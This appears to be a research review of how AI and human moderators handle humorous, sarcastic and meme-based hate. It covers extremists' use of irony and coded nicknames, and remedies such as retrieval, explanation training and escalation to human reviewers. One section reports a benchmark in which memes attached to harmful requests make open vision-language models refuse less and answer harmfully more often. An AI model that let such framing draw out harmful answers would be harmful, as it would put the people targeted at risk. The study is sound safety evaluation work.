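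Neither approach identifies sarcasm. Claude seems to treat a slur as hateful whatever surrounds it, while OpenAI's tool gives more weight to the positive wording. A platform using Claude would therefore tend to flag affectionate banter, and one using OpenAI's tool would tend to pass sarcastic abuse. Which system makes fewer mistakes depends on how common banter and sarcastic abuse are on the platform, which the templates don't show.

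The systems also disagreed about praise for hateful groups. Mistral's moderation tool scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Mistral's tool would probably flag the invented praise in the Musk post even though the post is satire, and OpenAI's would probably let sincere praise of the Klan through.

The exact gaps between scores are hard to interpret, because 0.5 from one system may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Fasching and Lelkes also tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the companies may have changed their tools since. The study is still good evidence that two platforms with the same rule could treat the same ambiguous sentence in opposite ways.

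*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two annotators had labeled each comment as harmful or harmless, with a kappa of 0.83. The models saw one comment at a time, without the video or the rest of the thread, and had to answer 0 or 1.

| Model | Harmful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
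| GPT-4.1 | 212 of 1,334 (16%) | 143 of 3,746 (4%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 167 of 1,334 (13%) | 354 of 3,746 (9%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 373 of 1,334 (28%) | 83 of 3,746 (2%) |

The models missed some hostile humor and wrongly flagged some harmless comments. Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham," which is an insult only to readers who know that Arkham is the asylum in the Batman stories. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile," although its cruelty is fairly obvious. All three models wrongly flagged "Y'all are so toxic," and GPT-4.1 also wrongly flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!"

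These examples come from a review of 200 disagreements. Muminovic didn't count how many involved humor, so the study can't show whether the models did worse on jokes than on other comments. Muminovic observes that Claude's wrongful flags often involved sarcasm and exaggeration. But Claude made only 83 wrongful flags in total, so it may still have flagged harmless sarcasm less often than the other two models.

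GPT-4.1's precision was 89% in this sample, where 26% of comments were harmful, but it would be about 31% on the invented platform used earlier, where 2% of posts are harmful. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, and the prompt contained no detailed policy, so the figures don't show how well a current LLM judge with a full rulebook would perform.

The sample included only comments that were still public, so the 1,334 harmful ones had stayed up on YouTube at least until Muminovic collected them. However, the annotators used their own definition of harm, and Muminovic chose videos with unusually high levels of abuse, so the 26% isn't an error rate for YouTube's moderation.

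### Posts by AI agents and refusals to comedians

Cui and colleagues labeled more than 30,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as humorous or not. The posts were all from before February 2026, and earlier researchers had rated each one on a five-level toxicity scale. Unsafe content was more common among the humorous posts, especially at the levels called "edgy" and "manipulative." In discussions of politics, identity and socializing, more than half of the unsafe posts were humorous.

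That last figure can be misleading without the overall share of humorous posts. If 70% of political posts were humorous and 55% of unsafe political posts were, the humorous ones would be less likely to be unsafe than the rest. Comparing unsafe shares avoids this problem, but the two labels may not be independent, since a rater may call a post edgy partly because it jokes about something sensitive.

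Cui and colleagues investigated whether AI agents use humor to mask unsafe content. Their study is evidence about what agents write rather than how systems judge it, because it didn't test whether a moderation system missed more of the humorous posts. Finding humor and unsafe content together also doesn't show that the humor hides the unsafe content.

The same paper includes a survey of 45 stand-up comedians, many of whom use AI models to polish or check their scripts. Among the AI users, 31.4% had encountered a safety refusal (25.7% occasionally and 5.7% frequently), which is consistent with 11 people out of 35. These 35 came from a single comedy community, and even if they were a random sample of comedians who use AI, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 48%.

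The figure is a share of people, not requests, so a comedian who had one refusal in 500 requests counts the same as one who had ten in twenty. Cui and colleagues suggest that comedians may have trouble recognizing risky material. The models may instead have refused harmless jokes, but the survey can't show which explanation is right because it didn't collect the scripts.

### Why there is no error rate for humor

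The Board's decisions can't show how often Meta makes moderation mistakes, because the Board chooses its cases. It received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and Gizmodo reports that it overturned Meta's original decision in 75% of 12 high-profile cases. That is about one case for every 108,000 appeals. The Board issues its short "summary decisions," such as those on the Harris-Walz image and the Musk satire, only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so every one involves an error.

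Appeals to Meta itself are far more numerous, but they are also a selected sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 satirical posts, 300 of them wrongly, and users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the others. The platform would receive 60 justified appeals and 35 unjustified ones. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 63% would succeed, although only 30% of the removals were wrong. Similarly, the 98% success rate for the Colombian cartoon covers one image and only the users who appealed.

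Wrongly removed satire is easier to notice than a hostile joke left up, because the user whose post disappears has a reason to complain. A hostile joke becomes a case only if someone sees it, objects, and keeps appealing after the platform refuses to remove it. Such jokes are therefore likely to be underrepresented among the cases, particularly those that circulate among people who agree with them. Counting cases also can't show whether people used humor to avoid moderation, and extremists' own instructions are better evidence of that.

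Platforms have the data to do better, but none appears to publish an error rate for humor. In 2022, Meta had no policy-by-policy accuracy figures for its image banks. The Oversight Board has asked Meta for the results of its hate speech accuracy audits, in a form that allows comparison between languages. As of May 2026, Meta had launched the first version of a new measurement system but had not shared its data with the Board. Even those figures wouldn't isolate humor unless Meta also recorded which posts were jokes.

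A proper estimate would start from a random sample that included posts the platform had left alone. On the invented platform used earlier, 40 of every 10,000 posts are harmful jokes, so reviewers would need to check about 25,000 posts to find 100 of them. If the system had missed half of those, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Sampling more heavily from groups and formats where jokes are common would reduce the work, as long as the analysts corrected for the uneven sampling. Reviewers should be able to identify the jokes, since HaHackathon's raters mostly agreed on whether a text was meant to be funny, but deciding which ones break the rule would be harder.

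## Is humor used deliberately to get past moderation?

Some extremists have written that they use humor as cover, but most of what they wrote concerns human readers rather than software. A hostile joke that gets past moderation is deliberate evasion only if its author intended the joke as cover and had moderation in mind. There is weaker evidence on whether such cover works and how common it is.

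### What extremists have written about their jokes

The most explicit document is a 17-page style guide for the neo-Nazi website the Daily Stormer. The guide leaked in 2017, and its presumed author is the site's founder, Andrew Anglin. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* reports that the site's administrator shared it with prospective writers in a chat channel and told them to learn it.

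*Welcome to the Dark Side* (Sinokki, 2025) quotes the guide, which is unusually clear evidence of intent. Anglin wants newcomers to be unable to tell whether the site's writers are joking. He says that sincere, angry hatred puts most people off, and he compares memes and humor to the cherry flavor in children's medicine. He tells writers to always call the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik a heroic freedom fighter, because he expects readers to assume it's a joke while part of their mind takes it seriously. He also calls the irony "obviously a ploy" and adds that he really does want to kill Jews.

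Sinokki connects this ambiguity to what the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls *figleaves*, phrases that make racism deniable. If someone insults a group and adds "only joking," the insult stays visible, but the speaker can deny meaning it. A code word instead hides the insult from anyone who doesn't know the code. A figleaf may therefore persuade a person to give the speaker the benefit of the doubt, but a keyword filter would still find the insult. An LLM judge could excuse the insult or flag it, since it processes the disclaimer too.

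Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist with a livestreamed show, has been almost as open as Anglin. A 2021 NPR report quotes a video in which he praises irony for giving "cover and plausible deniability" to his views. He says many issues, such as Holocaust denial, require the "maneuverability" that irony provides. Fuentes later told The Washington Post that a rant in which he questioned the Holocaust's death toll was a "lampoon."

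This use of humor is much older than automated moderation. In the same report, the historian Elaine Frantz describes how newspaper editors who supported the Ku Klux Klan after the Civil War joked about its attacks so they could deny them.

The statements by Anglin and Fuentes don't show what other people intend when they share similar jokes. Fuentes also had a second reason for using irony, which he called the language of his generation. Gavin McInnes, who founded the Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street violence, told NPR that its members are "funny dudes, not Nazis." Cassie Miller of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, considers their joking strategic, and the jokes alone aren't enough to determine who is right.

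### Whether the cover is meant for software

None of the passages that Sinokki quotes from the style guide mentions filters or moderators. The guide was for articles on the Daily Stormer's own website, where Anglin could publish whatever he liked. The guide allows racial slurs as long as the tone is half-joking. This makes more sense as advice for winning over readers than for getting past a filter, because slurs are among the easiest things for software to detect.

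In 2016, users of the message board 4chan started "Operation Google" in response to new anti-harassment tools from Google's Jigsaw unit. They replaced slurs with ordinary words and brand names, including "Google". Kantrowitz, in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, describes the code as a way to hide slurs from platforms. The Daily Dot disputes part of this, reporting that the users initially wanted everyone to know what the words meant, so that the AI would learn to treat "Google" as a slur and the company would censor its own name. If so, the joke was meant to cause false positives rather than to get hostile posts through.

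The clearest evidence of people trying to avoid automated detection comes from the boogaloo, a loose anti-government movement in the United States whose name refers to a coming civil war. Fortune (2020) traces the name to the 1984 breakdancing film *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*. Some supporters preferred the sound-alike "big luau," which is why they wore Hawaiian shirts to protests. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremism, reports that supporters originally used nicknames such as "luau" and "igloo" to bypass censorship (ADL, 2020).

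But once the nicknames became well known, supporters began to drop them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes private Facebook groups that replaced "boogaloo," "big igloo" and "big luau" in their names with terms such as "liberty." Many of these groups avoided detection and stayed online. Vice quotes a leading figure in the network who told followers to avoid the movement's terms because "the algorithms may be targeting them." He also promised to identify what had triggered the removals. In 2021, ADL found administrators of a newer group advising members not to share common boogaloo memes.

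The people who wrote most directly about algorithms therefore told others to give up the jokes. A nickname can get past a filter while it is unfamiliar, whether or not it is funny, but once moderators learn it, it makes its users easier to find. "Liberty" hides them better because so many other people use the word innocently.

In other cases, researchers have had to infer the purpose. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, studied comments on a TikTok video of a 2025 speech by Elon Musk. They found numbers, emojis and altered spellings that referred to Nazism, some of them in jokes, and concluded that commenters used these codes to avoid removal. But other commenters wrote Nazi slogans openly or used pictures of Hitler as profile photos, and some users explained the codes to newcomers, so the codes may have served to show group membership as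 much as to hide anything. Similarly, nobody has shown that the users in the Oversight Board's cases chose monkey emojis to get past Meta's software.

Liu, Geigle and colleagues (2022) argue in *FigMemes* that political memes often use figurative language to "cloak" propaganda and radical ideas. They labeled 5,141 memes posted on 4chan's politics board between 2017 and 2021. About 70% used at least one kind of figurative language, and 1,041 (20%) used irony or sarcasm. The labels don't record why people posted the memes. The board is known for openly hateful memes, so its users have little need to disguise their views there. Some may have made memes to spread on stricter platforms, but the data can't show how many.

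### Whether the cover works

A joke can make hostility seem milder to readers. Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026), in *Subtle Cues, Major Shifts*, showed people in Germany a made-up social media feed that included a picture of arriving migrants. Some participants saw it with the caption "All scum!!" or a similar insult. Others saw a joke, such as "Prison hiking day!!", or a neutral caption. They then rated the post on five-point scales:

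| Rating | Open insult | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4.50 | 3.16 |
| Socially acceptable | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| Likely to incite violence against migrants | 4.37 | 3.31 |
| Humorous | 1.05 | 1.47 |

Participants found the jokes barely funny but judged them less harshly than the insults. However, the jokes also made a different claim from the insults. Implying that migrants are criminals may seem less hostile than calling them scum even without humor, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of humorous framing. Only 78 people saw either an insult or a joke, and most participants were students.

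These reactions could affect moderation, because Meta now relies on user reports before it removes many kinds of hateful posts. If a joke makes people less likely to report a post, its author could keep it online without fooling any software. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they would report the post, so this is untested.

Humor may also help extremist memes reach more people. *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour* (Schmid, Schulze and Drexel) analyzed 1,200 memes from German-language far-right Telegram channels. Memes that combined humor with explicit far-right narratives got more views than memes with only one of the two. Telegram does little moderation, so the difference probably isn't due to humorous memes escaping removal. But view counts don't show that the humor itself attracted the extra viewers.

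There is less evidence that humor helps harmful content get past automated moderation. In *Pictured hate*, Bogerts, Brodersen and colleagues (2025) write that memes get around both human and algorithmic moderation because their meaning is more open than that of plain text, but they didn't test any moderation system. A classifier missed the Brazilian joke about young footballers, but the controlled experiments so far don't show whether humor makes automated judges more lenient overall.

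### Memes in requests to AI models

A meme can also make an AI model more likely to answer a harmful request. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a benchmark called MemeSafetyBench. It has 50,430 pairs of memes and requests, with 46,599 harmful requests and 3,831 harmless ones. The memes come from existing public datasets. GPT-4o-mini sorted them by type of harm, and GPT-4o wrote requests related to each meme.

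The researchers tested 14 open models in three ways. They sent the request alone, sent it with the meme, or had the model describe the meme before they sent the request. A safety model called WildGuard then judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. These are the results for the harmful requests:

| Model | Refused, text alone | Refused, with meme | Harmful, text alone | Harmful, with meme | Harmful, after describing meme |
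|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 63% | 43% | 28% | 45% | 39% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 68% | 59% | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 71% | 52% | 18% | 34% | 24% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 82% | 58% | 9% | 30% | 22% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 78% | 68% | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 83% | 68% | 7% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62% | 17% | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75% | 39% | 18% | 51% | 31% |
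| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90% | 79% | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56% | 10% | 31% | 75% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55% | 12% | 31% | 69% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Vicuna) | 50% | 11% | 36% | 66% | 62% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Mistral) | 28% | 16% | 56% | 68% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B (Vicuna) | 46% | 20% | 39% | 55% | 46% |

Every model refused less often and gave more harmful answers when the request came with a meme. The share of harmful answers rose by 7 to 44 percentage points, averaging 22. Larger models were generally safer, but the meme still raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's share from 1.9% to 8.8%. Describing the meme first reduced the effect for nearly all models, though none became as safe as it was with text alone.

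Harmful answers didn't always provide what the user asked for. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave harmful answers 70% of the time when it received a meme, but a separate judge found that it completed only 17% of the tasks.

The humor in the memes may have had little to do with these results. Lee and colleagues also gave five of the models 514 of the requests with other kinds of images:

| Image sent with the request | Average share of harmful answers |
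|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Harmful text shown as an image | 48% |
| AI-generated picture | 51% |
| AI-generated picture with text | 54% |
| Meme | 59% |

The other images raised the share of harmful answers by 17 to 23 points, compared with 27 for memes, so most of the increase also occurred without a meme. The remaining difference may reflect how well the images fit the requests. GPT-4o had written each request for its meme, while the researchers picked the other images at random from matching categories. When the models first described the image, memes and AI-generated pictures with text led to almost the same share of harmful answers (47.0% and 46.5%).

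Like the refusals to write jokes, these results don't show how the models would moderate other people's posts. All 14 are small or medium-sized open models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

In a 2025 text-only test of four open models, humorous wording usually raised the share of unsafe answers.

### How common deliberate evasion is

Most people who share dark jokes probably aren't trying to get past moderation. Some of the suicide memes that Chen and colleagues studied express suicidal thoughts, and others comment on suicide as an issue. Schmid, Schulze and Drexel, who study far-right memes, write that most people use memes for benign purposes. But they didn't measure this, and no published study appears to have estimated what share of hostile jokes are framed as humor to avoid removal.

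Bogerts and colleagues analyzed 40,728 images from German-language Telegram channels, many of them far-right or devoted to conspiracy theories. They classified 2,158 (5.3%) as demeaning women, LGBTQ people, Muslims, Jews, people of color or other groups. The researchers chose particular channels and filtered the images to find more memes, so this isn't the share for Telegram as a whole.

Humor appeared in 70% of the misogynistic memes, 52% of the anti-LGBTQ memes and 12% of the antisemitic ones. The antisemitic memes more often presented supposed facts (44%).

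People on Telegram probably didn't use humor mainly to disguise views that could get them into trouble. If they had, antisemitic memes should have contained more of it. Open antisemitism is taboo in much of German society and can have legal consequences, yet the neo-Nazi channels attacked Jews without humor. Misogynistic memes, by contrast, often used familiar jokes about women that many people tell openly. People may still hide antisemitism in other ways, such as coded references to powerful elites, and they might have more reason to joke on a stricter platform.

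A joking tone would be a poor sign of deliberate evasion, even if such evasion is more common than it seems. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, 40 of every 1,000 jokes are harmful. If people had written half of those to get past moderation, a system that treated every joke as an attempt at evasion would be wrong 98% of the time.

Rare attempts can still matter, because one propagandist's meme can spread through thousands of people who just find it funny. If prejudiced norm theory is right, the joke can also loosen restraints on prejudice, whatever the person sharing it intends. A platform can remove a joke that breaks its rules without proving that anyone meant to evade moderation. Knowing the intent mainly helps the platform predict whether people will change their methods when its systems improve.

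Researchers could learn more by comparing the same people's posts before and after a platform tightens enforcement. If people use humor to get past moderation, jokes should make up a larger share of their hostile posts afterwards. The comparison would have to include removed posts, because jokes could also become a larger share of the remaining posts if the platform's software was better at catching plain insults than jokes.

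## Tests of remedies: context, explanations and finer labels

Researchers have tried to reduce errors on irony and memes by supplying background information, training models to explain a post before judging it, and labeling training data in more detail. Most of these remedies raise benchmark scores, but the reported scores often overstate the gains because the baseline had no labeled examples to learn from or the test set was small.

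### Supplying missing background

Two methods for detecting sarcasm divide the work among "agents", which are separate prompts to the same language model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, combine agents with retrieval, which means looking up related material before answering. Their system handles a post in four steps:

1. It finds the three sarcastic and three sincere posts in the training data that most resemble the new post. GPT-4o writes a short reason for each one's label.
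2. A planning prompt decides whether the new post seems to violate an expectation, depend on outside knowledge or use simple irony.
3. Agents chosen to suit that type analyze features such as the literal meaning, exaggeration and relevant facts.
4. A final prompt combines their analyses into a probability of sarcasm and a written explanation.

The system averaged a macro-F1 of 77.7% on four datasets, compared with 67.8% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Without retrieval it scored 75.1%, so the retrieved examples account for less than a third of the gain. They helped most on the tweets from SemEval-2018 and made no difference on lines from television shows, where the sarcasm may depend on tone of voice or facial expression.

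(At least one published figure is wrong. For the tweets, the paper gives a macro-F1 of 87.1% and an accuracy of 86.3%, but with two classes macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy.)

The retrieval step finds labeled posts from the same dataset, not news reports or encyclopedia entries. Any facts about people or events come from what GPT-4o learned in training. The examples may therefore help mainly by showing how the dataset's annotators used the word "sarcastic", which GPT-4o couldn't learn from the plain prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggles with new memes and cultural references because it has no earlier examples of them to retrieve.

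Similar posts can also mislead the system. One harmless tweet joked about people who refer to themselves in the plural and mentioned another account. The search returned mocking tweets about other accounts. In the later prompts, the system then identified mockery in the new tweet too and called it sarcastic with a probability of 0.85. About 97% of its errors on the SemEval tweets were non-ironic tweets labeled as ironic. Its accuracy implies that it mislabeled roughly 22% of the non-ironic tweets this way and missed only 1% of the ironic ones. A platform that used it to excuse ironic posts would therefore let some sincere hostility through.

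WM-SAR, the method in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, tries to fill in the context that a post lacks. One agent rates how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. A second generates a plausible situation for the post, and a third rates how people would normally judge that situation on the same scale. The system then calculates

*D* = literal rating − expected rating

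If someone says "lovely weather" during a downpour, the words might score 0.8 and the situation −0.6, so *D*, the gap between them, would be 1.4. Another agent estimates how likely the speaker is to intend sarcasm. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these scores into a verdict.

WM-SAR averaged a macro-F1 of 75.0% on three datasets, compared with 73.0% for the same language model with a plain prompt. On one set of debates, every published accuracy is a multiple of half a percent, which suggests a test set of 200 posts, so the two-point gain there would amount to four posts. The researchers also fitted WM-SAR's logistic regression and its threshold to labeled data, an advantage the plain prompt didn't have. WM-SAR took 7.7 seconds per post, compared with 0.9 for the plain prompt and 19.4 for RAM-SD.

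Scores for the same method also vary widely between the two papers. CAF-I, an older multi-agent system by some of the RAM-SD researchers, averages 76.8% in *RAM-SD* on the three datasets that both papers use, but 64.3% in the WM-SAR paper. Different test splits and language models could explain the gap, but it is far larger than RAM-SD's 1.4-point lead over CAF-I.

Generated context can cause mistakes. One sarcastic post reads, "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." Someone who had seen the publication might have recognized the sarcasm, but WM-SAR rated both the words and the situation it had generated at 0.8, so *D* was zero and it labeled the post "not sarcastic".

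Context that a model generates adds no information about the author, so it can't lower the minimum number of errors as real context can in the earlier example of 100 identical captions. Neither paper measures how much the author's profile or the real conversation above a post would help. The Oversight Board recommended explanations from users whose posts are satire, which would be another source of real context.

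### Training models to explain before they judge

Training a model to explain a meme before judging it could help it connect the picture with the caption, but the ordinary version of this training led to worse verdicts in the tests by Xu and colleagues. *ExPO-HM* reports better results from a method modeled on the training of human moderators. The researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three parts:

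1. The model receives each training meme with a policy manual and learns to name the type of attack and the group it targets.
2. It then practices writing an explanation followed by an answer, and correct answers earn a reward. The first half of the practice covers only attack types and targets. The second half mixes these with yes-or-no questions about hate.
3. A bonus encourages the model to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

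The bonus depends on the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*d*) ln *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d*) is the probability of answer *d* after the model writes its explanation. *H* is 0.69 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. A correct answer with *H* of 0.1 or less earns the full bonus of 0.2, while an equally confident wrong answer loses 0.05.

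On Hateful Memes, the method reached a macro-F1 of 81.1%. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, reached 74.5% with the same computing budget. Adding the policy manual raised that to 75.8%, putting the detailed questions first raised it to 78.4%, and adding the bonus raised it to the full 81.1%.

Training the model to answer directly gave 75.0%. Some of the full method's six-point gain may come from the extra labels rather than the explanations, because the direct model learned from one kind of label at a time, while the full method used both yes-or-no and detailed labels.

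Li, Chen and colleagues (*SarcasmReasoner*, 2026) used video clips, which include the speaker's voice and face. They had a large model write eight analyses of each training clip, citing evidence from the words, sound and picture, and trained a smaller model on the analyses that reached correct verdicts. They then rewarded the smaller model for correct verdicts and for citing evidence that was actually in the clip. Another model, trained for the purpose, checked the evidence.

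On MUStARD++, a set of 1,202 sitcom lines, the new system raised macro-F1 from 54.64% to 72.13%. But the starting model had no training on the task and did little better than chance. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler classifier, reached 70.14% after training on the same clips. The published scores imply a test set of 181 clips, on which the new system made 50 errors and the support vector machine made 54.

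Most of the gain came from the first round of training, which alone reached 69.05%. The later differences on MUStARD++ were not statistically significant. On Chinese stand-up comedy, the full method scored 77.09%. It was significantly more accurate than the first round of training alone, but not significantly more accurate than reinforcement learning without the reward for real evidence.

The table compares each method with a simpler system trained on labeled examples. It includes ProKDA, the method from *Learn Before You Judge*, which trains a model on background knowledge before training it to make judgments. All scores are macro-F1.

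| Method | Test | Same model, prompt only | Simpler trained system | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM-SD | Four sarcasm datasets | 67.8% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| WM-SAR | Three sarcasm datasets | 73.0% | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| SarcasmReasoner | MUStARD++ | 54.6% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| ExPO-HM | Hateful Memes | 65.9% | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| ProKDA | Hateful Memes | 60.2% | 75.2% | 83.4% |

For SarcasmReasoner, the gain shrinks from 17 points to two when the comparison is with a trained system. The two meme methods keep a lead of six to eight points. (Their prompted scores differ, although both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mainly because the ExPO-HM prompt asked for an explanation first.)

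### Do better explanations cause better verdicts?

Explanations and verdicts often improved together in these studies. In *ExPO-HM*, for example, people rated the explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 after standard reinforcement learning. These results don't show that the explanations produced the additional correct verdicts, because the same training could have improved each separately.

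ProKDA's results suggest that a model doesn't need to write an explanation before each verdict. It answers only "yes" or "no", yet it scored 2.3 points higher than ExPO-HM with the same starting model. That difference could be chance on a test of 1,000 memes, but the bare answers were at least not much worse.

Learning from explanations beforehand seemed to help ProKDA. This background stage added 6.3 points of accuracy when Xu and colleagues left out the final review of uncertain memes, but only 3.1 points when they included it. GPT-4o wrote the background material with access to the correct label and the targeted group, so ProKDA may have benefited from those details as well as from the facts.

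The explanations and the verdicts also improved at different stages. Three people rated how sound the explanations were on a five-point scale:

| Stage of training | Soundness of explanations | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.14 | 63.4% |
| After background stage | 3.51 | 74.7% |
| After all stages | 3.67 | 83.5% |

After the background stage, accuracy rose by another 8.8 points while the explanations hardly changed. The raters saw explanations only for hateful memes, so their scores don't show whether the model would invent an insult when explaining a harmless meme.

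A model can correctly report that a speaker is smiling but misinterpret the smile. In *SarcasmReasoner*, raters compared visual evidence from the full system with evidence from a version without the evidence reward. On MUStARD++, they preferred the full system's evidence in 55% of comparisons and the other version's in 14%, and the rest were ties. The published scores imply that the full system missed about 17 sarcastic lines, compared with 27 for the other version, but wrongly labeled about 33 sincere lines as sarcastic, compared with 27.

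Li and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. They suggest removing the sound or picture to test whether the model relied on the evidence it cited. With memes, researchers could replace the model's explanation with one for a different meme just before the model gives its verdict. If the verdicts rarely changed, that would mean the explanations had little influence on them.

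### Finer labels

Some errors arise because one label has to cover several kinds of harm. *Beyond Hate* gives 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset two new labels. *Incivility* means a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. *Intolerance* means content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, violent speech or stereotypes that disqualify a group. The memes divide as follows:

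| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Separate labels for incivility (tone) and intolerance (content) would distinguish rude banter that attacks no group from a hostile joke in polite words. The original "hateful" label agrees with the intolerance label on 89% of the memes, so it already tracks content more than tone. Its main gap is political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents. Only 35% of the 63 memes with political intolerance are labeled "hateful".

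I2-Hate (2026) makes a different distinction, labeling intent and impact separately. The earlier joke about the wife and the treasure shows what each scheme would record:

| Question | Answer for the treasure joke |
|---|---|
| Is the tone uncivil? | No. The joke contains no swearing or open insult. |
| Is the content intolerant? | Arguable. One annotator might see support for violence against women, another a pun about one imaginary wife. |
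| Does the author intend harm? | Unclear from the text. Someone who loves puns and someone who hates women could both tell it. |
| Is the impact harmful? | It depends on the audience. |

A single "harmful" label doesn't show which of these answers led to it. With separate labels, a platform could remove a joke because of its content or impact, but suspend the author only if there was evidence of intent. The uncertain answers would still be just as hard to reach. *Beyond Hate* also has no label for whose view a meme mocks, so annotators could mark satire as intolerant because it repeats a bigot's words.

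The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, on the old and new labels. They tested GPT-5.1 with only a prompt. In the table, "harmful" means hateful under the old label and intolerant under the new labels.

| Model | Labels | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Old | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen | New | 36% | 9% |
| LLaVA | Old | 75% | 1% |
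| LLaVA | New | 52% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Old | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | New | 16% | 21% |

Both open models missed far less harm with the new labels, but they also flagged more harmless memes. Qwen's *d′*, a measure of how well a model separates harmful items from safe ones, rose from about 1.5 to 1.7, while LLaVA's fell from about 1.7 to 1.3. The new labels seem mainly to have made the models more likely to flag memes. A platform might get much of that effect by lowering its threshold for flagging.

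Training on the old and new labels together raised Qwen's accuracy from 77% to 82% on hate and from 76% to 81% on intolerance. These test scores may reflect a lucky run, however. When the researchers repeated the training with five random starting points and checked the models on validation data, accuracy on intolerance averaged 69% with both sets of labels and 76% with only the new ones.

Finer labels are also harder for annotators to apply. After the two experts discussed their interpretations and reviewed the memes they had disagreed on, they agreed well with each other (kappas of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance). Each agreed much less with a trained non-expert, with kappas between 0.37 and 0.42. A platform would have to teach this distinction to a large moderation staff, many of whom would start as non-experts.

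### Passing ambiguous cases to people

The methods above give a verdict on every item, however ambiguous. A system can instead abstain when it is unsure and pass the item to someone who knows the language and culture. In a simple version, the platform accepts a verdict only if

max(*p*, 1 − *p*) ≥ *c*

where *p* is the probability that the content breaks the rule and *c* is the minimum confidence, such as 90%.

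This helps only if the system's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that most groups of verdicts with at least 90% confidence were more than 95% accurate, and that accuracy dropped clearly when confidence was between 50% and 60%. But they measured this on memes the model had been trained on, so its confidence would probably be less reliable on new ones.

*ExPO-HM* reports an average entropy of 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones on validation memes, which the model had not trained on. The model was less certain when it was wrong, as it should be, but both averages are close to zero. Any verdict with less than 90% confidence has an entropy of at least 0.325, so given the average of 0.048, at most 15% of the wrong verdicts would reach a person if the platform set *c* at 90%. Sampling several explanations for each meme, as Liu and colleagues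 do at Meta, might reveal more of the doubtful cases.

To reduce errors, human reviewers also have to be more accurate than the system on the items they receive. On the invented platform described earlier, the system made 68 errors on 1,000 jokes. Suppose it passes 100 of those jokes to people, including 34 that it would have judged wrongly. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time make 10 errors on them, and the total falls from 68 to 44. Reviewers who are right 66% of the time make 34 errors, so the total stays at 68 despite the expense of the review. At two minutes per joke, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes for every 10,000 posts on the platform.

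These papers don't measure how accurate or fast such reviewers would be. The Brazilian football video shows why their background matters, since Meta sent it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. A 2024 paper by Agostina Calabrese and colleagues, cited in *ExPO-HM*, found that structured explanations make moderators faster. But a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead a reviewer to repeat the system's mistake, so a trial would need to measure accuracy as well as speed.

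### Counting wrongly removed satire

Researchers developed all of these methods on benchmark data, and the published scores are little help in estimating how much satire a platform would wrongly remove. The sarcasm datasets have no labels for harm. *Beyond Hate* reports how many harmless memes each model flagged but doesn't separate satire from the rest.

PrideMM, one of the datasets that Xu and colleagues used, has labels for both hate and humor. Researchers could use it to count how often a system flags humorous memes that are not hateful, but Xu and colleagues report only overall scores. The test set contains 260 harmless memes. If half of them are humorous and a system flags 10% of those, the estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Researchers could then detect a remedy that doubles the rate of wrongful flags, but not one that raises it by a few points.
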